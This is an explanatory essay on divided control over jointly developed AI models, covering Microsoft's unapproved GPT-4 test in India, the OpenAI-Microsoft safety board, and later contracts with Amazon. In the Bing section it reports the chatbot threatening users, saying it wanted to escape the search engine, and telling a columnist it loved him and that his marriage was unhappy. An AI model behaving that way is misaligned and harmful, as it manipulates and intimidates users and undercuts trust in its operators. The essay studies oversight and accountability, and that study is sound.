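# Joint product development between AI labs and other companies, and divided control over deployed models

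## What joint development is and which controls can be divided

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. They increasingly build models and products with other companies, including phone makers, cloud providers, toy makers and defence contractors. The partner provides data, computing power, engineers or customers, and often gets rights over the result in return. It may be allowed to alter the model, run it on its own servers, sell it, or decide when to release it to the public. Several companies then have some control over the same running system, and sometimes none of them has full control.

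Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant Apple released with its iOS 27 phone software in September 2026, is one such product. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the models behind the assistant. Apple describes five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device, two on Apple's servers, and the most capable one on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. If the assistant started giving dangerous advice, which company could stop it?

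Apple could, for the most part, shut the models down. Apple writes in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control of the server software wherever the machines are, and that its devices accept only software it has cryptographically approved. It could presumably cut off the server models by withdrawing that approval. Google owns the machines that run the largest model and could cut their power, but the other four models would keep working. The two models on the phone don't need a server, so stopping them requires a change that reaches every device. Who can shut the product down therefore depends on which part is meant, even though Apple has kept unusually firm control.

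### Four arrangements behind the word "partnership"

Companies use "partnership" in their announcements for almost any link. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of ties between AI companies, lists IBM's embedding of OpenAI's models in its consulting platform as a partnership, though this may involve no shared model design. Asking what each side can do to the model afterwards is more useful than asking whether the deal is called a partnership.

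The loosest arrangement is access through an application programming interface (API). The partner's software sends a request to a model on someone else's servers and gets an answer back. Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27* says app developers can call outside models such as Claude and Gemini this way. The developer has no direct access to the model, and the lab contributes only what it sells to everybody, so this is not joint development. The developer does, however, decide what instructions go to the model.

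A licence to the weights goes further. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are learned in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model and alter it. If the licensee only runs the model and resells access, it is a distributor. Joint development begins when the licensee alters the model for its own product while the lab keeps some right over the result, such as a veto on release or binding rules on use. A lab that publishes its weights for anyone to download also contributes to whatever others build with them, but it keeps too little control for this to count as joint development.

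In joint training, both companies contribute to making the weights, and this counts as joint development when both keep rights over the model. They may contribute data, computing power, a partly trained model, or the outputs of a finished one. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one is called distillation. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), the Apple executive Amar Subramanya describes four of the Apple models as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". A distilled model picks up some of the larger model's behavior but doesn't contain its weights, so supplying the outputs gives a lab no technical control over the new model. The lab can keep some control only through a contract or by hosting the model.

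Distillation also makes faults harder to trace. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that different inputs can lead a model to the same output, and that outputs don't reliably show which company's model produced them. An investigator who finds a fault in the smaller model may be unable to tell whether it came from the larger one.

An AI lab and another company may build a whole product together, or set up a separate venture to do it. This is joint development even if the lab alone trained the model, because both companies decide what the product does, whom it serves and which safeguards it has.

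### The control rights, from training to withdrawal

A control right is the legal or technical power to make one decision about a model. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a matrix that names an owner for every task, from model design and deployment approval to incident response and notifying regulators. For a co-developed product, the owners are different companies, so assigning the tasks means considering what each one physically requires.

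Control starts with the training data and the weights. Whoever selects the data has the earliest influence on what the model can do, and whoever keeps the weights can shape everything that comes later. Sharing the weights is difficult because a lab can sue a partner that misuses its copy but cannot delete that copy from the partner's computers.

Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company can do this itself if it has the weights, or ask the host to do it. On Foundry, the Microsoft cloud service that runs OpenAI's models among others, a customer uploads prompts paired with the answers it wants and gets exclusive use of the altered model. Microsoft tests that model for harmful responses and marks it deployable or not deployable. The test is necessary because an earlier safety review covered the original model, which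 behaved differently.

System instructions and filters steer a model without changing its weights. A system instruction is text that the operator places before the user's words in every request. A filter is separate software that checks the request or the answer and may block it. Both are easy to change, and several companies can each add their own. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how companies can add instructions, often without seeing each other's, so that if the product starts to treat some group of people unfairly, a company cannot tell whether its own text, another company's, or the combination caused it.

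Hosting means running the model on servers that answer users' requests, and it gives the host other controls as well. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. After a lab delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that the lab cannot enter, so the lab cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft likewise runs OpenAI's models in its own environment, apart from OpenAI's services, and gives OpenAI no access to what customers type. A lab in this position usually has to ask the host if it wants to monitor its model or switch it off.

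Apple's arrangement with Google is a partial exception. Apple's devices send requests only to servers that can prove cryptographically which software they are running. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in the fleet, and for the most sensitive components it relies on proofs rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. These measures are meant to stop the host from altering the software or reading users' data, but the host can still turn the machines off.

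Release approval, the decision after a safety review to let users have the model, has technical preconditions. Reviewers need the exact version that users will get, including its fine-tuning, instructions and filters, and a way to hold it back. A company with both the weights and the servers can release a model without anyone's help. Where two companies each have a copy, a joint veto therefore depends entirely on their contract and on both companies' willingness to obey it.

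Monitoring use depends on the logs, which the host holds. On Foundry, Microsoft's software flags suspicious patterns, AI models review a sample, and Microsoft employees may look further. On Bedrock, the companies divide control of monitoring further. AWS's *Data retention* explains that human review is a condition of access to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its reviewers may read them, but Anthropic receives none of the content. Customers have to agree beforehand, or their requests fail. Eligible customers can get an exemption, which AWS assesses in coordination with Anthropic. So Anthropic sets the condition but relies on AWS to do the review, and cannot check that work against the conversations.

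Incident reporting requires somebody to notice a failure, understand it and tell those who can act. When control is divided, these abilities may be split between companies. The host has the record of what happened, the lab knows how the model was likely to behave, and the company that sells the product receives the complaints. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a company that deploys a system may be unaware of risks that others built into it, partly because those others may not know of them either. A duty to report does little unless the contract also requires the companies to share information with each other.

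The last control is withdrawal, and its difficulty depends on where the weights are. Whoever hosts a model on a server can refuse all requests or only those from one customer. Microsoft, for instance, can throttle or suspend an account for severe or repeated abuse. Withdrawing a model from phones requires a software update, which some owners put off. A licensee who holds the weights may still have a working model after losing the legal right to use it.

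### The problem of many hands

Such a division makes blame hard to place. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the same difficulty in government as the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He preferred to ask of each person whether an act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted freely and knowingly. He rejected the two usual approaches of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

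Thompson (2014) returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, noting that the knowledge of a defect and the power to repair it may have belonged to different people. This closely fits hosted AI models. A cloud provider that reads the logs may be unable to retrain the model, while the lab that could retrain it never sees the logs, so each has a respectable excuse for leaving a defect in place.

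Thompson is less forgiving of ignorance than this suggests. He argues that some faults are so common that a competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing the particular case. By the same reasoning, a lab that agrees to give up its access to the logs knows it will miss things and should arrange for someone else to check them. He also advises describing the failure narrowly. Even if nobody is responsible for "the harm the chatbot did", one company may clearly have skipped the test of the fine-tuned version. Narrow descriptions do not always assign responsibility for all of the harm, which can be greater than the individual mistakes seem to warrant. To address the rest, he proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor the structure itself and holding them responsible if they fail to do so, though he concedes the irony that this involves even more people.

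He wrote about people inside organisations, and companies differ from them. Two companies have no common superior who can order one of them to act, but they can write down beforehand who does what, and an injured person can sue them for sums that no official could pay.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes the levels at which it operates. No single person in a software firm makes all the decisions. Teams write separate parts and borrow others from outside, finished programs depend on other programs, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. Machine learning makes this recursive, because a company may build on a pre-trained model that is already the work of many hands. Nissenbaum also warned of "ownership without liability", the software industry's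 habit of claiming a product as its property while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm back through reused models as an "addressable technical challenge". If they are right, some of the obscurity is a choice, because companies could keep better records and share them.

### What research on AI supply chains adds

Cen and colleagues tried to count the organisations involved with AI models. Starting from 36 model makers, they ran monthly web searches and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations. Some were linked to a model maker through other companies. ByteDance, for example, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about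 80 percent of the ties between companies. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every respect they examined, one had the wrong status, and four could not be confirmed or ruled out from the sources.

The map is a better guide to which companies deal with each other than to the terms of their deals. It leans towards the large model makers that the search started from, relies partly on press releases, and misses private deals. Whether ByteDance, Microsoft or OpenAI could have cut off a given use depends on what their contracts allowed and who controlled the servers.

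Hopkins and colleagues come closer to that question, though they reason from a stylised health-care example and do not measure outcomes. They argue that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and spare capacity that let other industries isolate and correct faults. They distinguish halting a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and averting it (prevention). Halting a harm requires the power to withdraw the model, and correcting it may require access to the weights. Prevention relies on release approval and monitoring. Compensation requires only money, so a company that promises to pay for damage may be unable to stop it.

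Researchers disagree about how to assign responsibility when it is spread across several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the regulated company that uses the system primarily responsible, and bring in developers and integrators according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers in which different parties hold rights, and proposes to register who holds each. Under this proposal, recording a company as owner of the finished system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. An injured user will probably want a single company to complain to, but a small company that has built on a much larger company's model has good reason to want responsibility to match control more closely.

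### Three questions for every case

Who approved the release? The answer should name the company that took the decision and any other company that could have refused.

The contractual right to stop the system is separate from the technical ability to stop it, and a company with both still needs to know when there is a reason to use them.

Accountability concerns who answers when something goes wrong. Cooper and colleagues use a demanding definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, such as a court or an oversight body, that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. A voluntary apology doesn't meet this definition. The company that is legally responsible may also not be the one that can shut the model off, in which case the company that can has less reason to do so.

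## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board and the GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and provided the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. A licence let Microsoft use the models in its own products, including the search engine Bing. In 2021 the companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review and approve powerful models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

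### The board's design

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a statement prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. The board had to review any model that reached capability thresholds the two companies had jointly defined. This review was to take place before the model's first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product. For each review, teams prepared a file recording which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The file could cover adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and evaluations by outside parties.

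The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. This makes the trigger a little circular, because nobody knows whether a new model has crossed a threshold until somebody has tested it. The arrangement therefore relies on a first assessment outside the board, by whichever team has the model at the time. If the model is unfinished and still improving, that team also has to decide when to test it again.

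After the joint review, Microsoft carried out its own review of the model inside the finished product, where filters and other safeguards could make a difference. The companies therefore shared the decision about the model, and Microsoft handled the decision about the product. Hard cases at Microsoft could go to its Responsible AI Council, chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

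Microsoft did not name the DSB's members or explain how they voted, so it is unclear whether each company had a veto or one could outvote the other. Microsoft also did not mention any penalty for releasing a model without approval. It pointed out that the companies had set up the process "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same". That was to their credit, but it also meant that they answered only to each other if they ignored the board.

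### The test in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, according to a company statement that Semafor reported. The company said these first trials used earlier models.

By November 2022, a newer version of the chatbot was giving rude replies. On 23 November, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that a new Bing chat mode had argued with them and produced lines such as "I do not care or respect your feedback". The software developer Simon Willison drew attention to the thread in *Items tagged bing* (2023) and recognised the same faults that became notorious after Bing's public launch in February 2023.

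The complaint doesn't establish which model wrote the replies, because Microsoft had already run older models in India. This mattered later, when Microsoft denied that the tests had involved GPT-4.

OpenAI's board of directors learned of the test by accident. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker article about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. As the board member Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

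The reports don't clearly establish how much Altman knew, or when. Farrow and Marantz write that he "neglected to mention" the test, which implies that he knew of it. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from less senior staff, or if the leaders knew of a plan but not that Microsoft had carried it out. Madhyamam may also have confused the test with Bing's public launch, which OpenAI reportedly warned about. At least one OpenAI employee did know of the test and told McCauley about it.

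The allegation became public in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, was one of the organisers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he had made only one specific complaint to the New York Times. He said that some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it. Platformer thought that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed, and the complaint did look weak while Microsoft's denial stood.

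Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that GPT-4 had played no part in the Indian tests. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This admission is the best evidence that the test happened, because Microsoft gained nothing by contradicting its public denial. It is unclear how many people used the model, or for how long.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave further evidence in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to CryptoRank, she testified that Microsoft had bypassed the DSB when it deployed GPT-4 in India. She did not think the model posed a major risk, but she was concerned about the precedent.

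The jury also watched a video deposition by McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023. Piedmont Exedra reported that she spoke of Altman's resistance to oversight and of the directors' "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Her testimony fits the New Yorker's account, in which the board heard important things from other people first. But it concerned Altman's conduct in general, so it adds little to the evidence about India.

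### Two other disputes over GPT-4

Reports often run the Indian test together with two disagreements about what Altman told colleagues.

One of them was about changes to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The complaint here is that Altman misreported the DSB's decision, whereas in India Microsoft acted without waiting for one. The episode is also rare evidence of how the DSB worked. The DSB apparently considered the enhancements one at a time, and it did not approve them all.

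The other disagreement was about whether a new model needed a review at all. In a video deposition shown in court, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's legal team did not think the model had to go through the DSB, according to AI Directory. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the board anyway. Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared the model to skip review.

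Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put a harsher version to an expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. However, he was assessing facts that Molo hoped to prove, not testifying that they were true. Murati seems to have been talking about the same model. If so, her testimony contradicts part of Molo's version, because she said that the model did go through the safety board.

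Whatever Altman did in these two disputes, other people at OpenAI were able to correct it. Toner found out what the DSB had actually decided, and Murati could insist on a review because OpenAI still controlled the model. In India, the model was running in Microsoft's product, so an OpenAI employee who objected could complain to Microsoft or tell a director, but probably could not have stopped the test.

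### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of Bing, with a built-in chatbot, to a limited number of users. It did not say at first which model the chatbot ran on. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that people in the Bing preview had already been using an early version of the model for five weeks, GeekWire reported.

The chatbot's faults showed within days. A week after the launch, Willison (2023) collected examples in *Bing*, including errors in Microsoft's demonstration and the reply "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, declared its love for Roose and claimed he was unhappily married.

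Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gives the limit as five turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. Microsoft later explained that it wanted to limit "conversational drift". A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so odd replies can lead to more odd replies as the conversation gets longer. A new conversation starts without that earlier text.

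Microsoft could impose the limit quickly because it ran the service and did not need to change the model's weights. But the limit ended harmless long conversations along with the strange ones, and it left the model's underlying behaviour unchanged. Microsoft relied partly on OpenAI to correct that behaviour, and Mehdi said OpenAI's updates to the model would benefit Bing too.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing and had warned that reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time (agency summary in Lokmat Times, 2023). Digital Trends titled its article *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, but Microsoft may equally have considered the warning and decided that the risk was acceptable.

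OpenAI only gave a warning, although it had a seat on a board that could withhold approval. The DSB may have approved the model while other people at OpenAI still had doubts about the product. The launch may also have counted as a product decision, which the companies had agreed to leave to Microsoft. Or OpenAI may have preferred not to block its largest backer. Microsoft has said that the DSB reviewed GPT-4, but its 2023 statement doesn't date the review, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft waited for a review before launching Bing.

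Microsoft had a case for proceeding as it did. In the same statement, it described extensive red teaming (organised attempts to make the model fail) with OpenAI, followed by several rounds on the Bing application. It had also asked people with no hostile intent to look for harm in ordinary use. It then released the product in stages to fix problems before more people had access. Mehdi defended testing with the public, while *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises the practice. One argument for public testing is that laboratory staff might well not think to spend an evening trying to get a search engine to declare its love.

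But the justification for testing on the public is that the company learns from it, and the Indian complaint counts against Microsoft. A user had described much the same behaviour on one of the company's own forums more than two months before the launch. Either the report did not reach the people preparing the release, or they received it and went ahead. If the DSB had reviewed the Indian test beforehand, people at OpenAI would at least have known there were results to ask for.

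Mowshowitz thinks the test in India had a more lasting effect because it helped put the idea of Sydney into the text on which companies train later models. It would be hard to measure how much this changed those models, but ending the test could not have undone it.

### Why the breach had so little consequence

Part of the explanation is that little harm is known to have come of it. The known complaints from India are about rude and bizarre replies, and Campbell, who was testifying for Musk's side and had no obvious reason to play it down, did not consider the model very dangerous. The DSB also reviewed other releases, and Murati valued it enough to send it a model after hearing that she didn't have to. One missed review of a trial in one country is much weaker evidence against the board than repeated missed reviews would be.

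Even so, the model's harmlessness is a poor excuse for skipping the review, because one purpose of the review was to find out whether the model was harmless, and Microsoft didn't wait for the result. Campbell's worry about precedent is strongest here. If a partner may skip a review whenever it privately judges the risk to be small, the review no longer protects anyone from the partner's misjudgements.

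A narrower defence is that the people running the test may not have considered it a release. Microsoft's description of the DSB covers a model's "first release" and its "downstream deployment", and a product team might have thought a limited experiment in one country was neither. Microsoft is not known to have offered this explanation. It would be a weak one, since people outside both companies were using the model, but the agreement would have been harder to misread if it had explicitly mentioned tests on the public.

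It would then have been up to OpenAI to object, but it was in a poor position to punish Microsoft. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines, and in 2023 Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in the company. Campbell accepted under cross-examination that commercial AI products need computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. A lab that suspended such a partner's access to its models would risk its own future. This is an inference from the two companies' positions, and OpenAI may have complained in private.

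OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft, but they could dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists his failure to tell them about the India test among the grievances, along with the misreported enhancements and his personal ownership of an OpenAI investment fund. The directors were reluctant to explain the dismissal. After nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the board reversed its decision and McCauley resigned. The breach thus contributed to Altman's brief removal, but Microsoft, which ran the test, faced no publicly known penalty.

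Secrecy also protected Microsoft. The company told the British government in a statement that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4, but its account of the board left out the Indian test. The DSB may have reviewed a later version before the public release, but a civil servant reading the statement would naturally have assumed that the review came before any member of the public used the model. When Kokotajlo raised the matter the following year, Microsoft denied it, and by the time the company's correction became widely known, GPT-4 was an old model.

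The trial was unlikely to provide the missing sanction. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers at the outset that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and evidence about the DSB was relevant only so far as it supported that claim. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Its verdict did not decide whether Microsoft had broken its agreement with OpenAI.

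By Bovens's definition, Microsoft was hardly accountable for the test. The DSB could question the company, but the board was partly Microsoft's own and had no known way to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors could impose sanctions only within OpenAI. The court had power over the parties, but it was hearing a different dispute.

### What became of the board

It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Murati's testimony suggests that it kept reviewing models after GPT-4, but both companies have since described their own safety reviews.

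OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group by the spring of 2024, when it was preparing to release GPT-4o. According to the Sun Journal, the newly created group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders on whether changes are needed. Time for testing was short, and an OpenAI representative told the newspaper that the leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which had already been tested, if the tests found anything alarming. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviews before deployment, red teaming and closer oversight of higher-risk uses.

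These procedures may have replaced the DSB or operate alongside it. Separate reviews have an advantage, because each company's reviewers advise executives who can hold back that company's product. OpenAI's fallback plan was feasible because it had both versions of the model and could choose which to launch. But an advisory group at OpenAI has no authority over a release by Microsoft. If the DSB no longer exists, any power OpenAI has to prevent another test like the one in India depends on its contracts with Microsoft and on hearing about the test in time.

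The directors heard about it in 2022 because one employee spoke to McCauley. Since then OpenAI has disbanded two of the teams focused on long-term safety, including Campbell's. She left when it closed at the end of 2024.

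## Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon: who may use and release the models under the contracts

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their contract several times since 2019. They argued mostly about money and which cloud companies could sell OpenAI's models, but the contracts also determine who may hold a copy of a model and what they may do with it. Those terms affect whether a partner could again give users an unreleased model, as Microsoft did in India without the approval of the companies' joint safety board. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. For the later versions, the best public evidence is the companies' own short summaries.

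### A copy of GPT-3 and the AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It decided instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most kinds of work at least as well as people. OpenAI also announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two would develop supercomputing technology together.

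In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Musk complained in public that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman defended the deal in a text message to him, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," he wrote, adding that OpenAI could still release its work itself. The licence excluded other companies but not OpenAI, so Microsoft and OpenAI could each deploy GPT-3 without the other's help. OpenAI kept selling access to the model through its API.

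Microsoft's rights were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such a system. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would prematurely declare some impressive model to be AGI and end Microsoft's rights.

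A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was easier to assess than the original definition. It also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI would have to be capable of paying its investors in full before it could end the licence. But profit is a poor measure of danger, because a system could become very dangerous long before it earned anything near that sum.

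As a safety measure, the clause was useful only for keeping Microsoft from holding commercial rights over the most powerful systems OpenAI might build. Musk was worried about this in 2023, when he wrote that Microsoft might have "de facto control over AGI". The clause would not have helped with an ordinary model that had a serious fault. OpenAI could not have invoked it to stop Microsoft's test of a version of GPT-4 in India, because nobody would have called that model AGI. A declaration of AGI also would not have removed Microsoft's copies.

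### The agreement of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI was reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft's stake in it came to about 27 percent. OpenAI (2025) summarised the terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032, whether or not AGI arrived before then. Until AGI, those rights were exclusive, and only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, could offer OpenAI's models through an API. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Fortune reasonably called this a win for Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer change Microsoft's rights unilaterally. The companies did not explain who would choose the experts or what evidence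 the panel would need.

For models developed after AGI, Microsoft's rights came "with appropriate safety guardrails". This might mean that OpenAI could withhold a model until it was satisfied with Microsoft's safeguards, or only that Microsoft had to add sensible filters of its own, which would give OpenAI very little control. The companies did not disclose who would judge whether the guardrails were appropriate, or what would happen if they disagreed. The summary mentions no safety terms for earlier models, though the full contract may well contain some.

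The agreement separated research from other intellectual property. Research meant "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and Microsoft's rights to it lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research did not include a model's design, its weights or the code for running and fine-tuning it, and Microsoft kept its rights to those. The weights and fine-tuning code matter far more than the methods for control over a deployed model. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's newest training methods and still run and alter the models it already had.

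OpenAI counted any models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a commentary on the agreement, concluded that Microsoft could get access even to models OpenAI never meant to release. This is a fair reading, although a right to examine a research model does not necessarily include a right to sell it.

Microsoft could also try to build AGI itself, alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. The thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would have constrained Microsoft only later, if at all. A limit on computing power also doesn't require anyone to test the finished model.

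OpenAI gained the right to develop "some products" jointly with third parties. API products developed this way had to run exclusively on Azure, so Microsoft would host them, while other joint products could run on any cloud. OpenAI could, however, offer API access to American national security customers on any cloud, and Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. The companies did not specify which joint products the agreement allowed, or whether Microsoft had any say in releasing them.

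Under one of the published terms, OpenAI became able to release the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". The wording suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, probably for commercial reasons, since anyone can run a published model without paying either company. The criteria are not public, but they might exclude models that are too dangerous to publish or too valuable to give away.

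### Amazon's investment and the question of hosting

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that AWS was to be the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and to develop a runtime for agents with Amazon. A runtime is the software in which an agent operates, and it can keep the agent's memory, files and tools available between steps.

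These arrangements had to comply with Microsoft's exclusive rights. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the terms of their relationship had not changed. Azure remained the exclusive host of stateless APIs for OpenAI's models. The server behind a stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to resend the earlier conversation each time. Azure would also handle any stateless requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Frontier would stay on Azure too, so AWS would be selling a product hosted by its competitor.

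It was less clear whether Microsoft's exclusive right covered the runtime. OpenAI and Amazon could argue that it did not, because the runtime stored an agent's memory and so was not a stateless API. But an agent still has to call a model at every step, and each call can look much like a stateless request. Microsoft could argue that those calls belonged on Azure even if Amazon ran everything else.

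Microsoft said in the joint statement that it was excited to see what OpenAI and Amazon would build. But according to Foley, it "made some noises about disputing" the deal, though it did not take legal action.

The dispute was commercial, but it would have affected who could stop a misbehaving agent. If Amazon had run the agent's memory and tools while Microsoft ran the model, either company could have halted the agent by shutting down its own part, so splitting a product between hosts can make it easier to stop. But an investigator would probably have needed records from both companies to find out why the agent had misbehaved, which can make the product harder to repair.

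### The amendment of April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April 2026 with changes set out in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud, though they would still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to.

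Microsoft thereby gave up its exclusive right to sell access to the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). Index.vn reports that the change resolved an issue OpenAI had faced since the Amazon deal. Amazon no longer needed to show that its runtime fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS would offer OpenAI's models through Bedrock, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends Microsoft’s Exclusivity as Musk’s Lawsuit Goes to Trial*.

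In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Foley reads it the same way.

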